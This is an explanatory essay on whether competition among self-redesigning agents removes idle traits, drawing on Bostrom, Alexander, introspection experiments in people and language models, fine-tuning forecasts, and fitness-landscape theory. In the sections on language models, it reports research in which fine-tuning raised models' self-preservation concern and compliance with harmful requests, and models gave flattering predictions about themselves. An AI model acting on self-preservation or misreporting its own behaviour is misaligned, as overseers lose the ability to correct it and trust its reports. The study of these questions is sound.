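# Costs, risks and limits of knowledge when competing agents redesign themselves

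## The argument that self-redesign removes slack, and what it assumes

Self-redesign is a deliberate change that an agent makes to its own code, structure, values or habits, or to those of its successor. People do it in a small way when they train themselves out of a habit, and companies do it when they reorganise. Software agents could in principle go much further, since they consist of files that they, or a copy of them, can edit. Since at least the early 2000s, writers on the long-run future have worried that competition among many such agents could eliminate play, art and perhaps consciousness, even if nobody wanted that. This could happen if each agent can remove whatever does not help it win, and the agents that do so gain on those that don't.

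The argument is easier to inspect as a list:

1. Agents can edit themselves, or design the successors that will replace them.
2. Agents that edit towards fitness gain ground on rivals that do not.
3. Agents can tell which edits raise fitness.
4. The gain from those edits exceeds their cost and their risk.
5. So competition removes the traits that do not pay.

Premise 2 can fail, for instance if a government taxes the leaner agents heavily enough to cancel their advantage. The rest of the discussion is about premises 3 and 4, which look more like technicalities and are easy to accept without much thought, but may not hold.

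### A firm that plays games

Suppose a digital firm is a program that plans delivery routes for paying customers, rents its own servers, and can copy itself to open a branch office. It spends about 2% of its budget inventing and playing board games that no customer ever sees. Nobody asked for this habit, which is a by-product of how its builders trained it. The firm can edit its own code, and it has to decide whether to delete the games.

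The firm's fitness is its expected success in surviving, gaining resources and leaving copies or successors, so one lucky year does not count as fitness. The firm cannot measure its fitness directly and has to use fitness proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as quarterly profit or the score on a set of test routes. Deleting the games would almost certainly raise this quarter's profit, because it would free up servers. Whether it would also raise fitness depends on what else the games do. If the firm uses them to practice on unfamiliar problems, deleting them will hurt it in some later year, when half the roads in a city close.

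Slack is room to keep the games without being eliminated for it. The term comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, whose definition, as LessWrong gives it, is the "absence of binding constraints on behavior". He lists playing games and having fun among the things slack allows. A constraint can exist without being binding. As the essay *another look at slack* points out, a law against sleeping under bridges applies to rich and poor alike but does not bind the rich, who would sleep in their houses anyway. Similarly, the firm has to pay for its servers, but if it earns 15% more than it spends, that constraint is not binding and it can keep the games.

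A remark in the same essay nearly sums up the argument. Removing a constraint can leave someone with less slack than before, because the removal "enables and then requires agents to compete by spending their slack". Being unable to edit oneself is such a constraint. Firms don't have to delete their games while none of them can, but once they all can, a rival may already be saving the 2%.

### Bostrom's version

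In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) develops the argument at length, starting from mind uploading, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running the result as software. Uploads can copy themselves, and in his scenario they eventually learn to separate out mental modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Competitive uploads then begin to buy abilities such as arithmetic and language from different suppliers, and eventually outsource even the decisions about their own lives. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves lose ground because they are less efficient. The process could end in a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In a companion scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose humour, love, game-playing, art and other such pursuits, because repetitive labour turns out to be the fittest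 way of life.

Bostrom argues that nothing like this has happened yet because humans are out of evolutionary equilibrium. Most people have no great desire for offspring for their own sake, and a couple can produce only about one child a year, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations. Software has no such biological limit. A population of freely copying uploads could double in days or less, and no economy grows at that rate, so the surplus that had supported the games would soon disappear. Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a costly signal of quality, like a peacock's tail, partly because many such displays serve sexual selection and copies do not mate, and partly because an auditor who could inspect an agent directly would need fewer resources to prove its quality.

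Bostrom wants to undermine the confidence that evolution tends towards good things, and he says he is not claiming that this scenario will happen. He also separates two meanings of "outcompeted". An agent may run out of resources and go extinct, or it may survive indefinitely with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. In the second case, our firm could play its games forever, but someone who cares about how much play the future contains would still count the outcome as a large loss.

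Agents that foresee being outcompeted may give up the unproductive activity before selection removes it. This route depends on premise 3 more than anything else in the paper does. A firm that drops its games because of a forecast needs the forecast to be right, whereas ordinary selection works without anyone understanding it, because the leaner variant ends up with more copies.

A passage in the paper also counts against premise 3, though Bostrom uses it for a different purpose. He asks whether a careful society could prevent ruthless variants from arising. He thinks error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate random copying errors, but recombining modules or installing new capacities might have combined effects that nobody can fully predict. He treats this as a problem for the careful society, but it seems to be an equal problem for an agent trying to make itself ruthless. If the firm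 cannot predict how a new module will change its character, it is hard to see why it could predict how deleting an old one will affect its income.

In biological evolution, mutations constantly produce deletions, and selection keeps the few that help. If advanced agents copy themselves exactly, they lose this source of variation, and new variants come mostly from deliberate edits and the side effects of learning. The quality of the agents' own judgement then matters more than it did in biology.

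A common reply to this argument, called strategy-stealing, is that an agent that likes games can copy its rivals' methods, work as hard as they do, and use its winnings to play later, so it need not lose its liking for games. This may be right if the competition eventually ends. If it never ends, the agent has to suppress its inclinations permanently, a possibility Bostrom also mentions, and that is little better for anyone than deleting them.

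### Alexander on slack that pays

The blog post *Studies On Slack* (Alexander, 2020) describes an imaginary planet of eyeless animals. An eye needs three parts, evolved in order, and is useless until all three are in place. Each part increases the animal's food needs by 1%. An animal with a complete eye would outcompete all the others, but under perfect competition the eye never evolves, because animals with only the first part always lose to those with none. Where competition is weaker, some animals with partial eyes survive long enough for their descendants to evolve the remaining parts. With no competition at all, eyes would not spread even if they evolved.

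So slack can raise fitness in the long run, and a population that has lost all of it gets stuck. This doesn't by itself protect slack, because an animal that chose to compete less would die. Alexander thinks slack persists where larger units compete with one another and impose rules on their members. His examples are universities, which grant tenure because they want famous research, and Japan after the Second World War, which used tariffs to keep foreign cars out until its own carmakers could beat the American ones. These examples illustrate how slack could survive competition, but not how often it does, and he invites correction on the history of the car industry.

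He gives another example that bears on what it means for a trait to be useful. On a different planet, a solar flare arrives once an eon and kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Having a shield raises an animal's metabolism by 1%. Between flares, the unshielded animals outbreed the shielded ones almost completely, so the next flare kills nearly all the animals. Competition has removed a useful trait because the benefit comes on a longer timescale than the one on which animals compete. The firm's games could have a similar long-term benefit or be pure waste, and the quarterly accounts would look the same in either case.

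A designer, unlike blind evolution, can picture the finished eye and borrow money to cover the stages that lose money. Alexander notes that an animal has no equivalent of an investor. Agents that edit themselves should therefore escape some of the traps that stop evolution, but only if they can tell that the first two parts lead to an eye and not to two useless lumps (premise 3), and if they can bear the loss in the meantime (premise 4).

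### The break-even rule

Premises 3 and 4 fit into one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that an edit works, *g* the gain if it does, *L* the loss if it fails, and *c* the cost of finding, checking and installing it, which the agent pays either way. On average the edit pays when

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *L* + *c*

which rearranges to *p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*g* + *L*).

The firm's gains and losses are given here as shares of one year's income. Deleting the games gains the firm 2% if they are useless. If the deletion damages the route planning, the firm loses 10% before it traces the fault. Analysis and installation cost 0.1%. The edit is worth making only if *p* is above 10.1/12, or about 0.84, so a firm that is 80% sure its games are useless should keep them.

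If the firm can put the old version back within days, the loss from failure falls to 0.5% and the threshold falls to 0.6/2.5, or 0.24. (Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for uploads, in which a trusted copy of oneself has authority to reverse the change.) The firm should then delete the games today, even though its doubts are the same as before.

| Case | *g* | *L* | *c* | Edit pays if *p* is above |
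|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games cost 2%, failure hard to undo | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| Games cost 2%, failure easy to undo | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.24 |
| Habit costs 0.3%, failure easy to undo | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.75 |
| Habit costs 0.1%, failure easy to undo | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | never |

In the 2% cases the threshold depends almost entirely on *L*. Halving the cost *c* in the top row moves it by less than half a percentage point, while making the change reversible moves it by sixty points. So showing that agents are often wrong about themselves does little to support scepticism about self-redesign unless their errors are also very harmful, hard to notice or hard to reverse.

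The rule is crude, partly because it counts only a single year. If the 2% comes back every year for ten years and the loss falls only once, *g* is nearer 20%, and even the hard-to-undo edit is worth making once its chance of success reaches about 0.34. The rule also considers only the average outcome, which can mislead when competition is fierce. A firm on thin margins might not survive a 10% loss, in which case its real *L* is everything it has, and competition makes editing more dangerous. But a firm that will certainly go under without the extra 2% loses little more if the edit fails, so its *L* is close to zero and a 5% chance of success is enough. There is therefore no general answer to whether more competitive pressure leads to more redesign.

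A bet that is bad for every firm taking it can still spread through a population. Suppose a thousand firms delete their games with *p* at one half. On average they lose about 4% of income. But if each firm's outcome is independent of the others', about five hundred come out 1.9% ahead, and those are the ones with money to make copies. This is probably the best way to keep the conclusion without premise 3, but it requires both a supply of firms willing to take losing bets and independent outcomes. If the games are useful to every firm of that design in a way no one has noticed, all thousand fail together.

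### Impossible, slow, or incomplete

Doubts about premises 3 and 4 can support three conclusions that are easy to confuse: that self-redesign is slow, that it leaves some traits untouched, or that it is impossible. Either of the first two is enough for slack to survive. The third is false, since programmers change working software every day and the firm could delete its games at any time.

If redesign is merely slow, whether a firm ever finishes dealing with its idle habits depends on how fast new ones appear. A firm that can safely decide whether to keep or drop one habit a year, but picks up two more in that time as side effects of its other changes, will never finish. If it picks up none, it will eventually finish, however slowly.

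The bottom row of the table shows how redesign could stop with some traits untouched. A firm gains nothing by removing a habit that costs 0.1% of its income if removing it also costs 0.1%. This holds even if the firm knows itself perfectly, because *p* × *g* can never exceed *c*. Redesign therefore removes only the more expensive habits, and the cheap ones that remain can still add up. Fifty of them at 0.1% each cost the firm 5% of its income, more than twice what it was spending on the games, and they stay until the firm finds a way to remove them in bulk and pay the cost once.

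## How well an agent can know its own workings

To apply the break-even rule, the firm needs a value for *p*, the chance that an edit works. It has to get that value from its self-model, that is, its beliefs about how it works and how it would behave if changed.

A self-model can be accurate in some respects and inaccurate in others. The firm might correctly report its current state (it is halfway through a board game) but not know how it chooses a delivery route. It might even describe its route planning correctly but be unable to predict how the routes would change without the games. It needs that prediction to make the decision about the games, so evidence that an agent can report its states or describe its mechanism is less useful than it may seem.

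### People explaining their own choices

Psychologists can test what people know about their own choices by changing one thing about a situation, measuring whether it affects what people do, and then asking them whether it did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a series of small experiments of this kind. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

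In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the average frequency of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

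The experiment closest to self-redesign used a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some of the 152 students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased that impact. The students who had not read it then saw it and predicted how it would have affected them, and they made almost exactly the same mistake.

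Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked to explain their own reactions consult a theory about what usually causes such reactions. A graphic detail is a plausible cause of distress, but the position of stockings on a table is not a plausible reason for liking them. On this view, people are right about themselves when their theory happens to be right, and an onlooker with the same theory would do equally well.

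The experiments have weaknesses, several of which the two psychologists list. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who credited his mother's detergent may have been partly right, since the word pair was at most one of several causes. Later critics disputed the statistics in some of the studies.

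Another limit of the stocking result is that it holds for a group, and any one person at the table might have had a good reason for choosing the right-hand pair. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) avoided this problem with a card trick. Experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, they secretly swapped the cards, handed over the face the person had *not* chosen, and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only afterwards, they caught at most 26%, and they did no better when the two faces looked very different.

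Participants' explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed, confident and emotional as those for faces they had chosen. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde. A few still described the original face, so traces of the real choice sometimes survived. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) calls this effect choice blindness and presents it as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work.

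Defenders of introspection (reporting on one's own internal states) reply that people do report some current states well. Someone who thinks aloud while working through a puzzle gives psychologists useful data about the steps she is attending to. Nisbett and Wilson allow for this, since their experiments don't rule out accurate reports from someone who is interrupted mid-process and told to pay attention. But this defense applies only to reports of current states, and it gives little reason to think a reader can tell how a scene would affect her with a paragraph missing.

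### What language models report about themselves

Researchers can compare a language model's explanation of an answer with the computation that produced the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum while another works out that the last digit must be 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is a good account of addition and appears all over the text the model learned from, but it is not what happened inside the model. The model seems to have made the same mistake as the people with the stockings.

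Reporting a current state might be easier. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this called concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025. The experimenter records a model's internal activity while it processes text about a concept, subtracts its activity on neutral text, and uses the difference to represent the concept. They then add this difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and ask whether it detects an injected thought. To pass, the model must say yes and name the concept before it has started talking about it, because otherwise it could infer the answer from its own words.

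Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts in roughly a fifth of trials at the best settings, and it never reported one when nothing had been injected. Some models with less safety training did make this error. If the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the model's output and the model stopped reporting it.

Follow-up work suggests that the ability is real but narrow. The open-weight models (models whose internal numbers are public) in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) detected injections at moderate rates with no false positives, but they relied on largely separate mechanisms to notice an injection and to name what was injected. This fits the title conclusion of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which includes more than 61,000 injection trials on one model alone. The ability also seems to depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the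 baseline set-up of *Latent Introspection* (2026), where the injection affects only an earlier part of the conversation, it raises the model's probability of answering "yes" from 0.2% to just 0.3%.

An agent with this ability might notice that an edit had disturbed it, which is useful if the old version is still available. It would notice only after the edit, and the ability wouldn't show what the edit had disturbed.

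### Forecasting the effects of one's own training

It makes sense to ask whether a model can predict its current behaviour before asking whether it can predict its behaviour after a change. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve model set-ups behaved in nine kinds of test and asked the models to predict the results. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer in each subject when the user pushes back. A model predicted well if it correctly identified the subjects in which it would do this more often. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

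Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35. So the useful part of the answers came from a general theory of how AI assistants behave, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, by lowering the estimates of harmful behaviour. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour, although the study could have missed a small improvement.

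Predicting the effects of a change is harder. In 2026 a few groups tested this directly using fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models towards each of 24 traits and measured how the other 23 changed. In all three models, training for cooperation also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training it to claim sentience also made it more concerned with self-preservation.

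They also asked each model in advance whether training on one trait would raise, lower or leave unchanged another. The models got the direction right 60% of the time. Other ways of forecasting the side effects mostly did better:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning done on other models | 0.71 |
| The same model, merely instructed to show the trait | 0.58 |
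| Average side effects of the model's other fine-tuning runs | 0.58 |
| Prediction by Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model | about 0.35 |
| Prediction by the model itself | 0.24 |

The 0.58 for "other fine-tuning runs" means that much of what fine-tuning does to a model has little to do with the purpose of the training. Even training on examples designed to bring out no particular trait shifted one model's traits about half as far as the usual side effects did. That model also tended to drift back towards what it was before it was trained as an assistant, as though each new edit partly undid the old ones. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, on models well below the frontier, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger ones.

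A second group, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), got an even worse result for self-prediction in *Alignment Forecasting*. They tested how well forecasters could predict whether training a given model on a given dataset would make it noticeably more prone to some failure, such as deception or flattery. A forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Models forecasting their own failures scored 0.448. Chen and colleagues caution that these models were weaker than the other forecasters, so the low score may reflect poor forecasting in general rather than a particular difficulty with predicting themselves. The strongest models scored only about 0.65 when forecasting other models' failures.

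The best method, which scored 0.801, relied little on information about the model itself. An AI system read the training data and rated how coherently and how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined those ratings with how common the failure was in past runs and how prone the model already was to it. The choice of dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of model. For edits of this kind, an agent may therefore learn more from studying the edit than from studying itself.

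Outsiders also find it hard to predict how training will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers samples of training data and asked which behaviour the data would produce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a frontier model in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the datasets were found by searching for side effects that readers would miss, so the effects of everyday edits are probably easier to predict.

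Agents could also train themselves to predict their own behaviour better. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained on the results of many small experiments became substantially better at predicting how an edit to their instructions would change their behaviour. Changing a prompt is a much milder edit than changing the model, but the result shows that the skill can improve. However, when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed how the models behaved. They learned to predict the recorded behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. Any agent that edits itself often will have this problem, because each edit makes its self-model out of date.

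The best predictor in the table is what happened to other models after the same training, so a firm may learn more by watching a similar rival delete its games than by introspection. But it would have to let the rival go first and have access to the rival's results.

### Opening up the machine

Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, a digital agent can read its own files. Coding agents already read and rewrite their scaffolds, the ordinary code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent. The model itself is harder to understand, because it consists of billions of numbers that no programmer wrote and that have no comments explaining them.

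In 2017, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how far one can get in understanding a system with complete access to its parts, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They took the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari machines, and simulated all of its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment without error, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Because engineers fully understand the chip, Jonas and Kording could also check their results against a known answer.

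They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience. They disabled transistors one at a time, as one might study brain damage, and found some whose loss stopped Donkey Kong but not the other games. Those transistors support general operations, such as adding and moving numbers, rather than anything specific to Donkey Kong, and a game fails if it needs the operation that the disabled transistor supports. Other methods picked up a few real features, including the clock signal that synchronises the chip's operations, but nothing like the organisation that an engineer would draw.

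The firm could make the same error with its games. Suppose it switches off one component, and the games stop but the deliveries continue. The firm concludes that the component exists for the games and deletes it. But the component may handle some general operation that the deliveries also need when a road closes. With complete access, the firm can describe each part accurately and see what happens when a part is missing under the conditions it tried. To understand the part, it would have to know what the part contributes under conditions it has not tried. That requires a description in terms of functions, which the files do not contain.

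The comparison with the chip can be taken too far, because Jonas and Kording used methods designed for brains, and researchers have since developed tools specifically for language models, in a field called interpretability. The Anthropic team that used these tools to produce the account of how Claude adds judged that its method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even a short prompt could take a person hours to work through.

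By 2026 interpretability had produced detailed accounts of particular abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the detection of injected thoughts to a two-stage circuit. Some features shortly after the injection point respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Models not yet trained as assistants lack the circuit. This account describes what the parts do, and a designer could use it to strengthen the ability. But it covers only one ability, and outside researchers found the circuit, not the models themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that current models have at most "quasi-introspection", without full access to their own structure.

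Tools that examine a model's internal activity can also forecast the effects of training, up to a point. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) averages the internal activity that a training dataset produces in a model, injects the average into the untrained model, and observes how it behaves. For one behaviour, the method forecast a rate of 23.2%, but the rate after real training was 63.4%. The method got the direction right but badly understated the size, while checks that only searched the data for suspicious words or meanings forecast no change at all. An error that large could easily reverse the decision of a firm weighing a 2% gain against a possible 10% loss. The forecast took only about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of the actual training, so it may still be useful as a first check.

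### Relying on trials

An agent that can't predict what an edit will do can still make the edit and observe the result. Under the break-even rule, a weak self-model adds little to this. Suppose the firm starts with even odds that its games are useless, and its predictions about itself are right 60% of the time, as in Hunter and colleagues' experiment. A prediction that the games are useless raises *p* to 0.6, and the opposite prediction lowers it to 0.4. The firm should delete the games only if *p* is at least 0.84 when the deletion is hard to undo, or 0.24 when it is easy to undo. So whatever it predicts, it should keep the games in the first case and delete them in the second.

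A self-model matters more when there are many possible edits and each trial uses resources. Suppose the firm has 40 habits it could drop, and dropping 4 of them would help. If it tries dropping them in random order, it needs about ten trials for each improvement. If it tries only the habits that its self-model classes as worth dropping, it needs seven trials when the self-model is right 60% of the time and two when it is right 90% of the time. In this example, a firm with poor self-knowledge can still improve, but it needs several times as many trials.

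Ye and colleagues' search used trial and error in place of understanding. In one of their methods, a language model proposes descriptions of datasets, and the pipeline trains a small model on data written to each description, then carries the most successful descriptions into the next round with small changes. No step requires anyone to know why a dataset has the effect it does. This method and three others produced 6,575 datasets with side effects, and many of those side effects also appeared in models of other sizes and families. The search needed thousands of candidate datasets and looked for only eight behaviours, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

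## Predicting one change among many interacting parts

The number of trials such a search needs depends on how many other things each change disturbs. If the delivery firm redesigns its invoices, only the invoices change, but if it changes how it represents road maps, it may alter its routes, prices, fuel estimates and board games at once. That change is worth keeping only if the improvements outweigh the damage.

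### Random changes in a complex system

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher made this precise with a geometric model, which *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes in modern notation. An organism is a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each independent trait. Another point, the optimum, is the best combination of traits for the environment, and fitness falls as the distance *z* between the two points grows. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction and can alter every trait at once. The mutation is beneficial if it leaves the organism closer to the optimum.

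With two traits, a small mutation has almost an even chance of helping. With thousands of traits, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to the direction of the optimum, and a step at right angles takes the organism further away. For large *n*, the chance that a mutation helps is about

1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, meaning the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value.

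| Number of traits (*n*) | Chance of helping if *r* is 10% of *z* | Chance of helping if *r* is 1% of *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 million | 0.31 |

Smaller changes are more likely to help but achieve less. With 10,000 traits, a 1% change that helps closes only about 0.006% of the distance to the optimum on average. An agent that chose its step size perfectly and discarded every change that didn't help would still need about 34,000 trials to get halfway there. Biologists call this slowdown the cost of complexity. Some of Fisher's results depend on the optimum being fixed. In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, more complex organisms adapt in larger steps when the optimum moves and in smaller steps when it is fixed.

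### What a little self-knowledge adds

An agent that knows something about itself doesn't choose the direction of its change at random. If the agent is a distance *z* from the optimum and makes a change of size *r* at an angle θ to the direction of the optimum, the square of its new distance is *z*² − 2*zr* cos θ + *r*², so the change helps whenever cos θ is greater than *r*/(2*z*). For a change of 10% of the distance, cos θ must be greater than 0.05, however many traits there are. The angle must then be less than about 87 degrees, while an agent with no information would average 90.

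Suppose every trait is equally far from its best value, and the firm uses its self-model to choose whether to move each trait up or down, always by the same amount. The cosine is then the share of traits it moves the right way minus the share it moves the wrong way. For a cosine of 0.05, the self-model has to be right about only 52.5% of the traits. If it is right about 55%, each edit closes 0.5% of the distance to the optimum, and the firm gets halfway there in about 140 edits, compared with 34,000 blind trials.

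This calculation holds only if the self-model makes different mistakes each time. If it is wrong about the same 45% of traits at every edit, the first edit gains 0.5% and the second loses all of it, because each further step in the wrong direction does more damage than the last, while each further step in the right direction helps less. So a weak self-model can help an agent improve a great deal, but only if the agent keeps learning from the results of its edits.

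Whether agents have even a weak self-model of the right kind is disputed. The language models that Hunter and colleagues tested predicted the direction of a side effect correctly 60% of the time, which would be ample if they were equally good at judging fitness. But a model could know that training for cooperation makes it more compliant without knowing whether compliance will help it survive. The models that Chen and colleagues asked to forecast their own failures did slightly worse than chance. A self-model that is wrong more often than right gives a negative cosine, so an agent that followed it would harm itself with every edit. (If the agent noticed the pattern, it could do the opposite of what its self-model advised.)

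### Parts that depend on each other

Fisher's model has only one peak, and an agent can reach it by a long series of small improvements. In many systems this isn't possible, because the effect of changing one part depends on the state of others, which geneticists call epistasis. Suppose the firm's route planner and its dispatch system both use an old map format. Switching both to a new format would speed up deliveries, but switching only one would stop them, so a firm that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never switch.

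The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model describes systems of this kind. It has *N* parts, each of which is on or off. Each part contributes a randomly drawn amount to fitness, which depends on its own state and the states of *K* other parts. If *K* is 0, every part has a best state regardless of the rest, so the system has a single fitness peak and needs at most *N* changes to reach it. If *K* is *N* − 1, every part affects every other, so changing one part gives the whole system a new random fitness.

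A local peak is a design that no single change can improve. Each design has *N* neighbours that differ from it in one part, so at maximal interaction the chance that it is the fittest of the group is 1/(*N* + 1). There are 2^*N* designs, so the expected number of local peaks is 2^*N*/(*N* + 1). With 20 parts that is about 50,000, and only one of them is the best design. Less interaction means fewer peaks. *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens* includes a simulated landscape with 10 parts and *K* = 2 that had 8 peaks, compared with an expected 93 at maximal interaction.

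An agent that can edit itself can change several parts at once, which a bacterium mostly can't, so it may escape a low peak where no single change helps. If it has 1,000 possible edits, there are about half a million pairs, and it might be able to test them all. But there are about 8 trillion sets of five, so to find five changes that work only together, it has to know roughly which edits to try.

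Geneticists have measured how often such traps occur in real genes, at least on a small scale. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment that tested every combination of five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. Interactions between the mutations therefore rule out most routes to the improved enzyme, but it can still be reached.

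Larger measurements are more encouraging. Some real landscapes have many peaks but also plenty of uphill routes to the high ones. For one metabolic enzyme, uphill paths lead to all the high peaks from essentially the same very large region. Counting peaks can also make a landscape look easier to climb than it is. In NK landscapes with many parts and few interactions, uphill paths between distant designs almost disappear, because a conflict between two or three parts can block the way regardless of the rest of the design. Srivastava and colleagues caution that researchers have mapped too few landscapes in detail to say which kind is typical.

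Competition may also discourage the experiments that would get an agent off a low peak. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* simulated populations on rugged landscapes and found that they evolved mutation rates too low for their own long-term improvement. Alexander's eyeless animals were in a similar position, because the first part of an eye would have been too great a disadvantage.

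### Climbs that take too long

In 2019 the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev showed that on some landscapes a population cannot reach even a local peak in any feasible time. In one of his examples, which has only 120 genes, the climb would take longer than the time since the Big Bang even if a new beneficial mutation spread through the population every second.

This can happen even when there is only one peak, because the uphill path can be extremely long. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, build such a landscape from a chain of eight-part groups. The groups interact so that each added group roughly doubles the number of steps. Every step is an improvement, but parts have to switch back and forth many times before the climb ends.

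In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) proved that when each part depends on two or more others, there are NK landscapes and starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. This applies to any agent that makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements. He also extended the result to every search method that runs in a feasible time, but the extension relies on an unproved conjecture that most computer scientists believe. When each part depends on at most one other, an efficient method can find even the best peak.

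These worst cases show that hard landscapes exist, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether they are common in nature. There is some evidence that exponential times occur beyond a few contrived examples. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) found that on many landscapes the time to discover a new function grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence, even where selection favours the right direction over a broad area. Kaznatcheev's results also assume that the landscape stays fixed, which is reasonable only over short or moderate periods, because organisms change their own environment.

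An agent on one of these landscapes can keep improving and never run out of improvements to make. Kaznatcheev thinks biologists should therefore stop assuming that organisms sit at local peaks. He cites a laboratory population of *E. coli* that was still finding small improvements after more than 50,000 generations in an unchanging environment. Competition might likewise never finish optimising the firm. That does little to protect the games, since deleting them could be one of the first improvements.

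### Stripping down a bacterium

In 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter's research group put a synthetic copy of one bacterium's genome into a cell of a related species, and the result, JCVI-syn1.0, lived and reproduced. The group then set out to remove every gene the cell could do without. They first designed a minimal genome from what biologists already knew about each gene, but *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that this design did not produce a living cell.

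They then turned to trial and error. They inserted pieces of DNA into the genome at random, which disabled whichever genes they landed in, and looked at which cells still grew. After four rounds they had classed 240 genes as essential and 432 as dispensable. Losing any one of the other 229 slowed growth, by a little or a lot depending on the gene.

Testing genes one at a time misses some interactions. *Bacterial genome reductions* reports that when biologists deleted parts of the *E. coli* genome, they found pairs of genes where the cell survived losing either one but not both. This can happen when two genes do the same job. The firm would have the same problem if its games and some other idle habit were both ways of practising on unfamiliar problems. It could safely drop either one, but if it tested each separately, it would wrongly conclude that it could drop both.

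Clyde Hutchison and colleagues in Venter's group published the finished minimal cell, JCVI-syn3.0, in 2016. They had built a working cell even though nobody knew the exact functions of nearly a third of its genes (149 of 473). *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that the group could not assign 79 of those 149 genes even to a broad category.

The new cell took two to three hours to divide, compared with one hour for its parent, and grew in irregular shapes. Researchers put 19 genes back in a later version, JCVI-syn3A, to correct these problems. In 2023 Roy Moger-Reischer, Jay Lennon and colleagues reported that minimising the genome had cut the cell's fitness by more than half, and that the cells regained the lost fitness over 2,000 generations of ordinary evolution. The designers had been aiming for the smallest genome, not the highest fitness. An agent that likewise removed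 everything it could survive without might reduce its fitness and lose to rivals that had kept more.

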